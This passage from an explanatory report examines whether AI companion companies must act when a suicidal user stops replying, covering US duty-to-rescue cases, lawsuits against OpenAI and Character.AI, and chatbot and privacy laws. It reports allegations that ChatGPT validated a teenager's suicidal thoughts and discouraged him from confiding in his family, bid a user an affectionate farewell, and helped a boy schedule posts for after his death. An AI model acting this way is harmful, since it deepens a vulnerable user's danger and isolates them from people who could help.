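Availability is the larger obstacle. In the state survey that Trans Lifeline cites, the median share of crisis calls that led to a mobile team was 7%, with states ranging from 0% to 99%. A company would need to know in advance which places have a team that works at night, how quickly it arrives, and whether it accepts reports about a person who isn't answering. Where no such team exists, the company's only options at 1:45 are to call the police, call an ambulance or send no one.

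## Whether the law imposes a duty to warn or rescue

Suppose the company sends no one at 1:45 and Nadia dies that night. Her family finds the conversation and asks a lawyer whether the company was legally required to act. In most of the United States, the lawyer would start by explaining that the common law, which judges have built up case by case, does not generally require one person to rescue another. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown usually won't owe the family any money, even if he knew exactly what was happening. France, Germany and Quebec do require people to help someone whose life is in peril, so a user's family there might get a different answer.

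US courts recognise several exceptions to the general rule:

- Some relationships carry a duty to protect the other person. A hotel owes one to its guests, and a jail to its prisoners.
- Some relationships carry a duty to protect outsiders from the other person, as when a hospital has charge of a dangerous patient.
- Someone who creates a danger, even innocently, may have to take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.
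- Someone who starts to help may have to do it with reasonable care.

Nadia's family would have to show that the company falls into one of these. They would also have to show that reasonable care would probably have saved her, which is difficult because many people act within an hour of first thinking about suicide.

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

The best-known case is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

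California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist might do this by warning the victim or calling the police. The court's earlier ruling in the same case described a duty to warn, and people still use that name, but the 1976 ruling established a duty to protect.

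Nadia threatened nobody else, so her case is much closer to Bellah v. Greenspan, which a California appeal court decided two years after Tarasoff. Tammy Bellah's psychiatrist had concluded that she was at risk of suicide, and she later took her own life. Her parents argued that he should have warned them. The court refused to extend Tarasoff's duty to warn to cases where a patient endangers only herself. It reasoned that patients need confidentiality to speak openly, and that a duty to tell relatives about suicidal feelings could damage the treatment.

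Here a court accepted the earlier argument about lost disclosures, though there is no data on either side. Under its ruling, a California psychiatrist who received the same sentence from Nadia would not have had to call her sister Leila. It would be odd for a court there to demand more of a chatbot company.

The Bellah court rejected a duty to warn the family, but it accepted that the psychiatrist might have had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent his patient's suicide as part of treating her. What those steps were would have been a matter for trial, but the parents had brought that claim too late. The decision leaves a professional's ordinary duty to the patient in place, so a company that sells its companion as therapy would have more trouble explaining why it owed the user nothing.

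### Counsellors who are not therapists

Most AI companion companies are careful to deny that they provide therapy. The case that helps them most is Nally v. Grace Community Church, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1988. Kenneth Nally, 24, had been talking to pastors at his church about his depression. In hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of them that he was sorry it had failed, and they didn't tell his doctors. He died by suicide soon after leaving hospital, and his parents sued.

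The court found that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional. California courts had earlier required hospitals to protect suicidal patients, but those patients were in the hospitals' care and under their control. Knowing about a danger, or being able to foresee it, did not by itself create a special relationship. The judges also worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering informal counselling and would have no clear limit.

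A companion company could use nearly all of this. It has no custody of Nadia and no licence to treat her. Its app also referred her to 988, which is more than the Nally plaintiffs could show. If two pastors who heard a man say he regretted surviving owed him no duty, it is hard to see why a company that received one sentence about suicidal thoughts would owe one to Nadia.

The comparison is weaker because the court protected the pastors to keep volunteers and clergy willing to talk to people in distress. That reason doesn't apply to a company with paying subscribers, which can spread the cost of a safety team over all of them. The company also has a written record of everything the user said and software that looks for crisis disclosures, while the pastors had only their memories of what Nally had said. A court could distinguish *Nally* on those grounds without overruling it, though no court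 has to.

### A duty that begins with knowledge

Massachusetts has gone further for universities. Han Nguyen, a graduate student at MIT, died by suicide in 2009, and his father argued that the university should have prevented it. In Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2018), the state's highest court held that a university has a special relationship with a student, and must act, if it actually knows that the student has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated a plan or intention to die.

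The court also said the university must then start its suicide prevention protocol if it has one. Otherwise it must arrange clinical care and, if the student refuses, tell the student's emergency contact. In an emergency it may have to call the police or an ambulance. Staff who aren't clinicians do not have to look for intentions that a student hasn't expressed, and general suicidal thoughts, which are common among students, are not enough to create the duty.

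MIT won because Nguyen had never told its staff that he planned to kill himself and his earlier attempts had happened well over a year before he enrolled.

If a court treated a companion company like a university, the original Nadia would not trigger the duty, because she disclosed only suicidal thoughts. The version of Nadia who said she meant to die before morning would trigger it, as would one who reported an attempt. The Massachusetts court drew this line by asking what is fair to expect of people who aren't clinicians, and it is close to the line suggested by the invented figures for lives saved and lost. Her silence would not itself create the duty. Once the duty existed, though, her silence would affect which steps were still reasonable, because nobody could ask her anything.

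Courts may expect more when the person is a child. In Eisel v. Board of Education, Maryland's highest court considered the case of a 13-year-old who had told friends she was going to kill herself. The friends told the school's counsellors, who questioned her. She denied it, and they didn't tell her parents. She died soon afterwards. The court ruled in 1991 that school counsellors on notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, and observed that phoning a parent would have been a small burden. A company that has a linked parent's number is in a fairly similar position, although it doesn't stand in for the parent as a school does.

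### Whether the relationship is special

California's highest court held in 2018 that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. In the same decision, it described the usual features of a special relationship. One side depends on the other for protection, and the other has some control over the means of providing it. The relationship covers a defined group rather than the public at large, and it often benefits the side that carries the duty.

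Nadia's companion has some of these features. The company profits from her evening conversations, and her account sets her apart from the public, though a group of several hundred million account holders isn't very limited. She may well depend on the companion, and advertising a product as a friend who is always there encourages that dependence. A dedicated companion app would therefore be easier to bring under this test than a general assistant that she also uses for recipes.

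The comparison is weaker on control. A university can send someone to a student's room, and a hospital can watch a patient. The company controls what its software writes and whether anyone reads a flag, but it has no access to Nadia's home and may not know where she is. A court could limit the duty to the means the company does have, such as reaching a contact she has named. That would be sensible, but it would be new law.

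### Whether an automated flag counts as knowledge

The Tarasoff duty covers what a therapist knew or should have realised, while the Nguyen duty requires actual knowledge. Under Nguyen, much depends on whether a company counts as knowing something that only its software has processed.

It would be strange to treat every flag from a classifier as knowledge, because a flag is weaker evidence than a firsthand report. With the invented error rates used earlier, only about one flagged user in eight showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

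But errors in flagging don't make the message itself vague. If Nadia writes that she intends to die tonight, the company's servers hold her stated intention, even if the software misses it or confuses it with a line from a short story. A company that built a detector to find such messages, and found one, can't very convincingly argue that it didn't know about the user's intention.

If a company legally knew about a disclosure only once an employee had read it, the company would have an incentive to employ fewer reviewers. Treating storage of a message as knowledge would be absurd, because every company would then be treated as knowing everything its users have ever written. A workable rule would date knowledge from when a flag crosses the company's own threshold for human review, and then allow a reasonable time for someone to read the conversation. No court seems to have adopted such a rule.

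When one of OpenAI's trained Trusted Contact reviewers judges that a user may be in serious danger, that reviewer knows of the possible danger in the ordinary sense of the word, so the question of whether anyone knew does not arise in those cases.

### Starting to help

A company can also take on a duty it didn't previously have. In 1955 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a tugboat that had run aground, allegedly because the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse lamp go out. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it lit or to warn them that it was out.

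Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking. Under the usual test, someone who takes on a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety is liable for carelessness if the carelessness increased the risk of harm or the harm happened because somebody relied on the service. The duty normally goes no further than what the person took on.

Suppose the company sends Nadia the check-in at 1:43. It has undertaken to send a message, and perhaps to have a sensible reply ready if she answers, but not to find out whether she is alive. If the message fails to arrive, her family would have to show that this left her worse off than if the company had never offered check-ins, and usually they couldn't. A company that refuses to send check-ins because it fears this doctrine is probably overestimating the legal risk.

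The risk grows with what the company promises. If the companion told Nadia that someone was on the way, she might stop trying to reach anyone else. Relatives can rely on a service too. If Leila used to ring every night when her sister was low, she might stop because the app is supposed to alert her. Common Sense Media's testers often failed to trigger parental alerts, which is worrying because a parent who trusts the alerts has a reason to stop checking a child's phone. OpenAI's warning that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service limits what users can reasonably expect from it, but such a warning would be less help to a company whose alerts didn't work.

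### Suing over what the chatbot wrote

Families who have sued have mostly avoided the rule that strangers have no duty to rescue one another by arguing that the chatbot helped to cause the death. That rule is no defense for a company that makes a dangerous product. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, for example where the wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse.

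*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that plaintiffs are applying ordinary doctrines such as product liability, negligence and wrongful death to a new kind of harm. Their claims include "failure to warn", which in product cases means failing to tell customers that the product is dangerous. This is easily confused with the Tarasoff duty, but it doesn't concern alerting a relative about a particular user.

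Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She mainly claimed that the product was defective and had drawn him into a harmful attachment. She also told US senators in 2025 that the platform had no way to notify an adult. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech bars such suits. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, as Daily Journal reported. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so the court never ruled on whether anyone should have told his mother.

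Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16. They allege that over months of conversations before his death, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family (summarised by their law firm, Edelson PC, 2026). The first causes of action in their *First Amended Complaint* are defective design and failure to warn, in the product-liability sense.

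The Raines alleged in their original complaint that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stopped the conversations or got help. They asked the court to order OpenAI to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

According to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had significant risk factors before he ever used it. The referrals are a fair reply to the charge that the product pushed him towards death, but a much weaker reply to the charge that the company knew he was at risk, because the software presumably detected signs of risk each time it recommended help.

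In another case, according to the Minnesota law journal's account of the allegations, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time for him to end his life, and the chatbot answered with an affectionate farewell. A reply like that falls under the claims about causing harm, whatever a court decides about a duty to send help.

The two kinds of claim can also overlap, because a company whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide might then have a duty to try to prevent it, under the exception for people who create a danger. A partial precedent involving humans is the 2017 case in which a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over her boyfriend's suicide, partly because she called neither the police nor his family after urging him to go through with it. Nadia's companion did not encourage suicide, so her family could not make this argument.

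### The suits of June and October 2026

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI and Altman on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, who lived in Montréal. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide and that the company failed to deal with dangerous conversations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that Alice had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died. Her girlfriend was also asking ChatGPT for guidance in Alice's last days, and Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’* reports that it urged neither of them to get help. Urging a user to get help is a lesser step than alerting someone else, and a court could accept this allegation without deciding whether a company must contact anybody.

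In October, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints within two days, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. If they win, OpenAI may have to be more truthful about its safeguards, but that alone wouldn't require it to have a plan for users who go silent.

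Among the private suits, the one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, comes closest to alleging a duty to rescue. His father alleges that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suit also alleges that on 22 April Mathias asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death, and that ChatGPT gave it.

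If that is accurate, someone had weeks to step in while Mathias was still writing. OpenAI would presumably have had to find a Lebanese emergency service that would act on a report from California. Telling his father would have been simpler, if OpenAI had a way to reach him. According to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege in two of the other October suits that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Both are alive and recovering, so their cases concern what the chatbot wrote over several months.

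Focal News reports that Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits before him by December 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) on coordination includes Raine among the cases, and Tech Justice Law expected its October suits to join them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. But most relationships that carry a duty to protect are services, so OpenAI may also have to argue that ChatGPT is a kind of service that carries no such duty.

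The courts are unlikely to answer this question quickly. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July that there could be 50 or more suits. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expects the litigation to last for years.

### Suing over what the company knew

The clearest claims that a company knew and did nothing concern violence. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for "gun violence activity and planning". According to 凤凰网, employees discussed whether to call the police and decided not to. After OpenAI banned the account, she opened a second one. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself.

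Victims and their families are suing OpenAI in federal court in California for negligence and for aiding the attack. In further suits filed around the start of September, they allege that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this.

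If the plaintiffs can prove what they allege about these discussions, it won't matter whether a flag alone counts as knowledge, because people read the flag and argued about it. OpenAI's defence focuses instead on duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, in a motion that became public in less redacted form on 7 December. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

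That defence follows the outline of Tarasoff in arguing that the company isn't a therapist and that the user named no particular victim. Only the first argument would help in a suicide case, where the potential victim is the user. But a family suing over a suicide would still have to overcome Bellah and Nally, so they could lose even if the Tumbler Ridge families won.

OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a widow is suing it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's claim not to have known is more plausible if no employee looked at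 the conversations, which again gives companies a reason not to look.

Judges have issued several orders in these cases, but the prominent ones decided other questions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, go ahead without waiting for a related state case, but he did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The December order in the Tumbler Ridge cases made most of the shooter's chat records public (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Mondaq's review concluded that courts had not adopted any general duty for chatbot companies.

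A ruling on the Tumbler Ridge motions could be the first to directly address a duty to alert, or it could avoid the subject. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. If the judge agrees, a Canadian court would probably decide whether there was a duty, and its answer would not bind a court in California.

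### Whether there should be a new duty

Since existing law probably wouldn't help Nadia's family, some people want legislators to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a duty of care that would make chatbot companies take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. The group points out that companies can quietly drop voluntary safety features that get in the way of growth. Its proposal covers how companies design and test their products and wouldn't necessarily require them to alert anyone, but the same reasoning applies to alerts.

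The strongest argument for a duty to act is that the reasons for the old rule against one apply poorly to companion companies. Judges were reluctant to hold a bystander liable because many others might have helped, and because the law would be forcing people to act who had done nothing to get involved. A companion company has invited the user to confide in it, earns money from the conversations, and may be the only one that knows about the crisis. A narrow duty, modelled on Nguyen, would require the company to respond when a user states an intention to die or reports an attempt, following a protocol written in advance. It would not require the company to guess at hidden intentions or send police to every user who goes silent.

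The main objection is that liability would push companies only towards overreacting. The family of a user who died can sue for a great deal, while a user who was woken by police but was never in danger has a much smaller claim and good reasons not to publicise it. Company lawyers would therefore lower the threshold for alerts, or have the companion end the conversation whenever anyone mentioned suicide, and both would be bad for the original Nadia. A duty would also oblige all companies to scan everyone's private conversations, including companies that now choose not to.

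Legislators could address much of this by protecting companies that follow a reasonable published protocol, whether or not they send help, and by holding companies liable for careless false alarms as well as careless inaction. With both rules in place, a duty to act when a user reports an attempt in progress seems justified. The duty is harder to defend when a user has only stated an intent, because the harm from discouraging disclosures could outweigh the benefit. It also couldn't help someone who runs an open model on their own laptop, because no company receives their messages.

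## What chatbot and privacy laws require and allow

Courts have not placed a general duty on chatbot companies, but legislators have begun to impose specific ones. Nearly a dozen US states now require a companion to respond to a crisis disclosure. In general, it must refer the user to a crisis line, as Nadia's companion did when it gave her the 988 number within seconds.

### Duties that end with the referral

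California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

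SB 243 doesn't cover what the company should do after the referral or when a user stops replying. From July 2027, companies must report the number of referral notices they issue each year. Nadia's referral would count the same whether she called 988, fell asleep or died. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already made such referrals almost every time.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and has slightly broader wording. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. The protocol must include a referral but can include more. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). A prosecutor could argue that addressing suicidal thoughts sometimes takes more than a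 referral, and a company could answer that a referral is the only response the legislature specified. No court seems to have ruled on this.

Many other states have followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Not all of these laws deal with suicide. Nearly a dozen states require companies to detect suicidal disclosures and refer users to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

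JCOTS's list of provisions shared by most of the state proposals includes crisis referrals, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and annual reports, but not follow-up with the user. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources, but JCOTS's summary of the bill doesn't mention follow-up. No US law now in force seems to specify what a company must do when a user goes silent.

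### California's new law for children

California went further for under-18s in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", apparently named after Adam Raine. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

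- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, and tell the child about it, unless the notice could put the child at risk of serious harm;
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or a similar crisis line.

A button that dials 988 satisfies the second option, but it only works if the child presses it. If a 15-year-old stated a plan and then stopped replying, the company could comply without telling anyone, even if a parent had linked an account. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. *SB 1119*, an analysis from the California Legislature, describes that version's duty to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs that the child was at substantial risk.

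The final law requires the company to notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves. The company must then also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These duties would help a family find out what happened, but they take effect too late to prevent the harm.

The same law makes check-ins harder. Push notifications must be off by default for children, and only a parent with a linked account can turn them on. An app that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply these protections to everyone. On such an app in California, even Nadia, who is an adult, couldn't receive the 1:43 notification unless the company actually knew her age. Memory of past conversations must also be off by default, except for information needed to keep a child safe, so the company could still keep a note of the disclosure.

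A company would also need to word its messages carefully, because it must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A message with a crisis number and the words "You can keep writing here" is probably acceptable, but "I'm always here for you" might not be.

The default time limits could themselves cause a silence. A child may use a companion for only one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes this, and GovBuddy's text of the law has no exception for a crisis. A child who disclosed suicidal thoughts after 59 minutes might be cut off a minute later. The company would at least have to provide a crisis referral, and it should record that its own software ended the conversation.

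### A bill to pause the conversation

Another California bill, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin's AB 1988, which she called the PAUSE Act, would have covered adults as well. The April 2026 version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), applied when a user made a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.

After the first such statement, the chatbot would have encouraged the user to seek human support, displayed 988's contact details, and warned that a second such statement within 72 hours would lead to a "crisis interruption pause". During the pause, it would have stopped the conversation and shown the crisis contacts again. The pause would have lasted until one of the company's human moderators reviewed the messages and decided what to do.

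The bill would have required the company to publish a policy covering the moderator's options, which could include ending the pause, suspending the account, or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) explains that the bill only required a person to "take a hard look" at the conversation and work out what the policy required. The bill itself did not require any of the listed actions.

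Pellerin argued that chatbots are not therapists and that a clear break would direct people to trained professionals. The bill's findings cite crisis counselling research in which pauses reduced emotional intensity and impulsivity. Didi Hirsch, a mental health charity, sponsored the bill. Helms (2026) reports in *Legislative Update* that the state board that licenses therapists also supported it and recommended training for the moderators. A broadband industry group opposed the bill because it considered its definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

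But a mandatory pause would also interrupt the conversation. Suppose Nadia writes at 1:12 that she wants to die, and writes it again at 1:20. The app stops answering, and the bill set no deadline for the moderator's review. If the pause is still in force at 1:45, the company can't infer anything about her condition from her silence, because it stopped the conversation. She might call a helpline instead, but none of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents reported doing that. The warning after her first message would also give her a reason not to mention suicide again.

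The bill would also have missed many users who go silent. It would have required human review only after a second statement, so nobody would have had to read the conversation of a user who made one statement and stopped writing. Even the first step might not have applied to the original Nadia, who wrote that she had thought about killing herself but did not clearly express an intent or desire to do it.

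The Assembly passed AB 1988, but Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June 2026, and Helms reported in July that the bill had died in the Senate's privacy committee. If legislators return to the idea, they could keep the human review and drop the pause. The user could then keep writing during the review, and a moderator could still review the conversation if the user stopped.

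### Bills and rules that bring in other people

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) came closer to requiring companies to send help. It would have required a company with at least 500,000 monthly users to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police within 24 hours of learning that a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The company would have used information it already had or could get by asking the user.

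If the company didn't have enough information for responders to act on, it would have had to urge the user to contact emergency services and record why it had not notified anyone. A company that reported in good faith would not have owed damages just for reporting, unless it had been grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct.

The bill had no rule for silence, but the duty would have continued after a user stopped writing because it depended on what the company knew, not on whether the user replied. The bill's main weakness was its 24-hour deadline. Many suicidal crises pass within hours, so a company could have met the deadline long after the most dangerous period.

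Virginia's Senate passed the bill on 17 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). The bill did not become law that session, and the legislature referred it to JCOTS for study. In August, JCOTS recommended that Virginia try again to regulate chatbots. The JCOTS options for crises include referrals and published protocols, but not the 24-hour notice.

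In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a broader duty in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, if a user clearly says they intend to kill or harm themselves, a human has to take over the conversation, and the company has to take prompt steps to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The company would collect these contacts from minors and elderly users when they register. Regulators can change a draft after consultation, so a company operating in China has to follow the final wording.

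If the user has already gone silent, a human who takes over the conversation will have nobody to talk to. But the duty to contact someone doesn't depend on a reply, so the Chinese draft would cover a user who stated an intention and then stopped replying. The drawback is that some users would have to name a contact even if they didn't want to. A person who enters a relative's number because the registration form requires it has not made the considered choice that justifies a trusted contact.

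### Telling the police and telling a sister

A company that decides to alert someone also needs to know whether it may reveal what the user wrote. The main US federal law on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that provide communication services to the public, or that store and process data for the public, from disclosing the contents of users' communications.

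One of its exceptions lets the company disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. That person can be the user. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it.

If Nadia reported an attempt in progress, the company could therefore pass her messages to the police or a public 911 centre. The exception wouldn't let it pass them to her sister Leila or to a 988 centre run by a private charity, because neither is a governmental entity. It also wouldn't cover a police force in Lebanon, because the Act's definition includes only federal, state and local bodies in the US.

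The company would normally rely on Nadia's consent to tell Leila. The Act lets a company disclose a message if the person who sent it agrees, and Nadia can agree when she names Leila as her trusted contact. The company would probably need consent even if the alert didn't quote Nadia, because the Act treats information about the substance or meaning of a message as part of its contents. An alert that Nadia had mentioned suicide would very likely include such information. The company may give a private person other records, such as the time of Nadia's last login, but Leila wouldn't learn from a login time alone why she should worry.

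It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots, and no court seems to have settled the question. Congress wrote it mainly for services that carry messages between people or store and process customers' data. When Nadia writes to a companion, the company's own software receives the message and answers it. The company could argue that it is the intended recipient, and the Act allows disclosure with a recipient's consent. Nadia's lawyer could reply that the company stores her conversations for her, much as an email provider does, and that she never meant to confide in its staff.

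Until one does, a cautious company would report emergencies to a public agency and get consent before telling a relative. Adam's Law partly allows for this uncertainty. It does not require a company to do anything that violates federal law, and it requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. A teenager who keeps the accounts linked after reading that notice has arguably consented to an alert.

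HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, usually doesn't prevent such alerts because it doesn't apply to most companions. It covers health insurers, firms that process health claims, most healthcare providers, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Nadia's app is none of these. HIPAA could apply if a hospital hired the company to run a companion for its patients. Even then, it would allow a good-faith disclosure to someone in a position to help, including a relative, to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

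State privacy laws can be stricter. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts how companies use health information they infer about a person. A flag that marks Nadia as suicidal would be such information. Virginia's general privacy law has an exception for immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety. Washington's act doesn't seem to have one as broad, which is another reason to get consent in advance. Regulators can also take action against a company that breaks its privacy promises, so an app that tells users their chats stay private has to state the exceptions.

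### Vital interests in Europe

In the European Union, the legality of sharing a user's information depends more on whether the user can consent than on who receives it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is that the use is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which generally means their life. OpenAI relies on this phrase in its help page for Trusted Contact.

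A disclosure of suicidal thoughts is health data, so the GDPR requires a second, stricter justification for processing it. A company can use vital interests as that justification only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

A user who reports an attempt and then stops answering may well meet this test, because she may be unconscious. Nadia's original case is harder. Someone who is asleep or has put down her phone is unavailable, but not clearly incapable of consenting. If she wrote back at 1:50 to refuse an alert, and seemed able to decide, the company could no longer use this ground under European law, however worried it was.

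British law also has a ground for safeguarding adults at risk, which can apply when a company cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent. Explicit consent is simpler if the user has named a contact, but the user must be able to withdraw it at any time.

Unlike the US exception, the GDPR does not limit emergency disclosures to public bodies, but the company still has to show that each disclosure is necessary. It could justify giving an ambulance service Nadia's address and her report of an attempt. Telling a sister who lives 300 miles away would be harder to justify if the ambulance was already on its way, unless Nadia had agreed.

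Vital interests also can't justify scanning everyone's messages in advance, since most users are in no danger. The company would need another basis for that, such as explicit consent. This is probably why Facebook left the European Union out of its suicide prevention programme.

### Whether the law should require detection

All the chatbot laws described here depend on software that can recognise a crisis disclosure. Hanson criticises legislators for requiring such software without defining what would be good enough. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson knows of no validated, highly accurate method for predicting self-harm intent at scale outside clinical settings.

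The software also misses indirect statements. In one test Hanson describes, a person mentioned wondering about death lately. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A company whose software makes such mistakes will report too few cases to the state, but more sensitive software may intrude on people who were only venting.

Hanson's third objection is about privacy. To find the few users at risk, a company has to analyse many intimate conversations and keep sensitive data, while privacy laws push it to collect less. Developers also need real conversations to improve their detectors. Details in those conversations could identify the writer, but removing them may also remove the context that gives a sentence its meaning.

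The JCOTS study contains an indirect reply to Hanson. It accepts that the evidence on chatbots is still thin and that untested laws carry risks. But it argues that legislators waited too long to regulate social media, while companies made voluntary promises that mostly failed and withheld the data that researchers needed. The lack of conclusive evidence then became a reason for further delay. JCOTS would therefore legislate now, require companies to report what happens, and review the results after a year.

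For referrals, JCOTS has the better argument. A mistaken referral may irritate someone but rarely does serious harm, so even an imperfect detector can be worth requiring. A mandate would add little surveillance at OpenAI, which already scans conversations for signs of suicidal intent, but a good deal at a small company that doesn't. Hanson's point about prediction also applies only partly, because California's wording concerns suicidal thoughts, not future attempts. Clinicians measure such thoughts with tested questions, including those in the Columbia scale, but the companion would have to ask them instead of guessing the answers from a chat.

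Hanson's criticism is much stronger when a flag can lead to an alert or a police visit, because a false alarm then exposes a private conversation to other people. Companies also need to know what standard they will be held to. Hanson suggests that legislators consider human review of cases the software may miss and clearer legal protection for companies trying to balance safety and privacy, and a law on silent users would need both.

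California could also make companies' annual reports more useful by having them include the number of users who stopped writing after a referral and the number who came back within a day or a week, without naming anyone. Companies can't add those figures now because SB 243 limits the reports to the items it lists, but they could publish the figures themselves.

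## How to train and audit a companion's conduct after the last message

A company can comply with most of these laws by controlling what its companion writes in reply to a crisis disclosure. AI developers also focus their training and testing on replies, and have published far less about how their products behave after the user stops writing.

### Why silence is hard to train on

A language model first learns to continue text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to behave as they want. In one common method, people write good replies to sample conversations and the model learns to imitate them. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, people or software grade them, and training makes replies like the higher-graded ones more likely. Both methods need a conversation that ends with a reply someone can grade.

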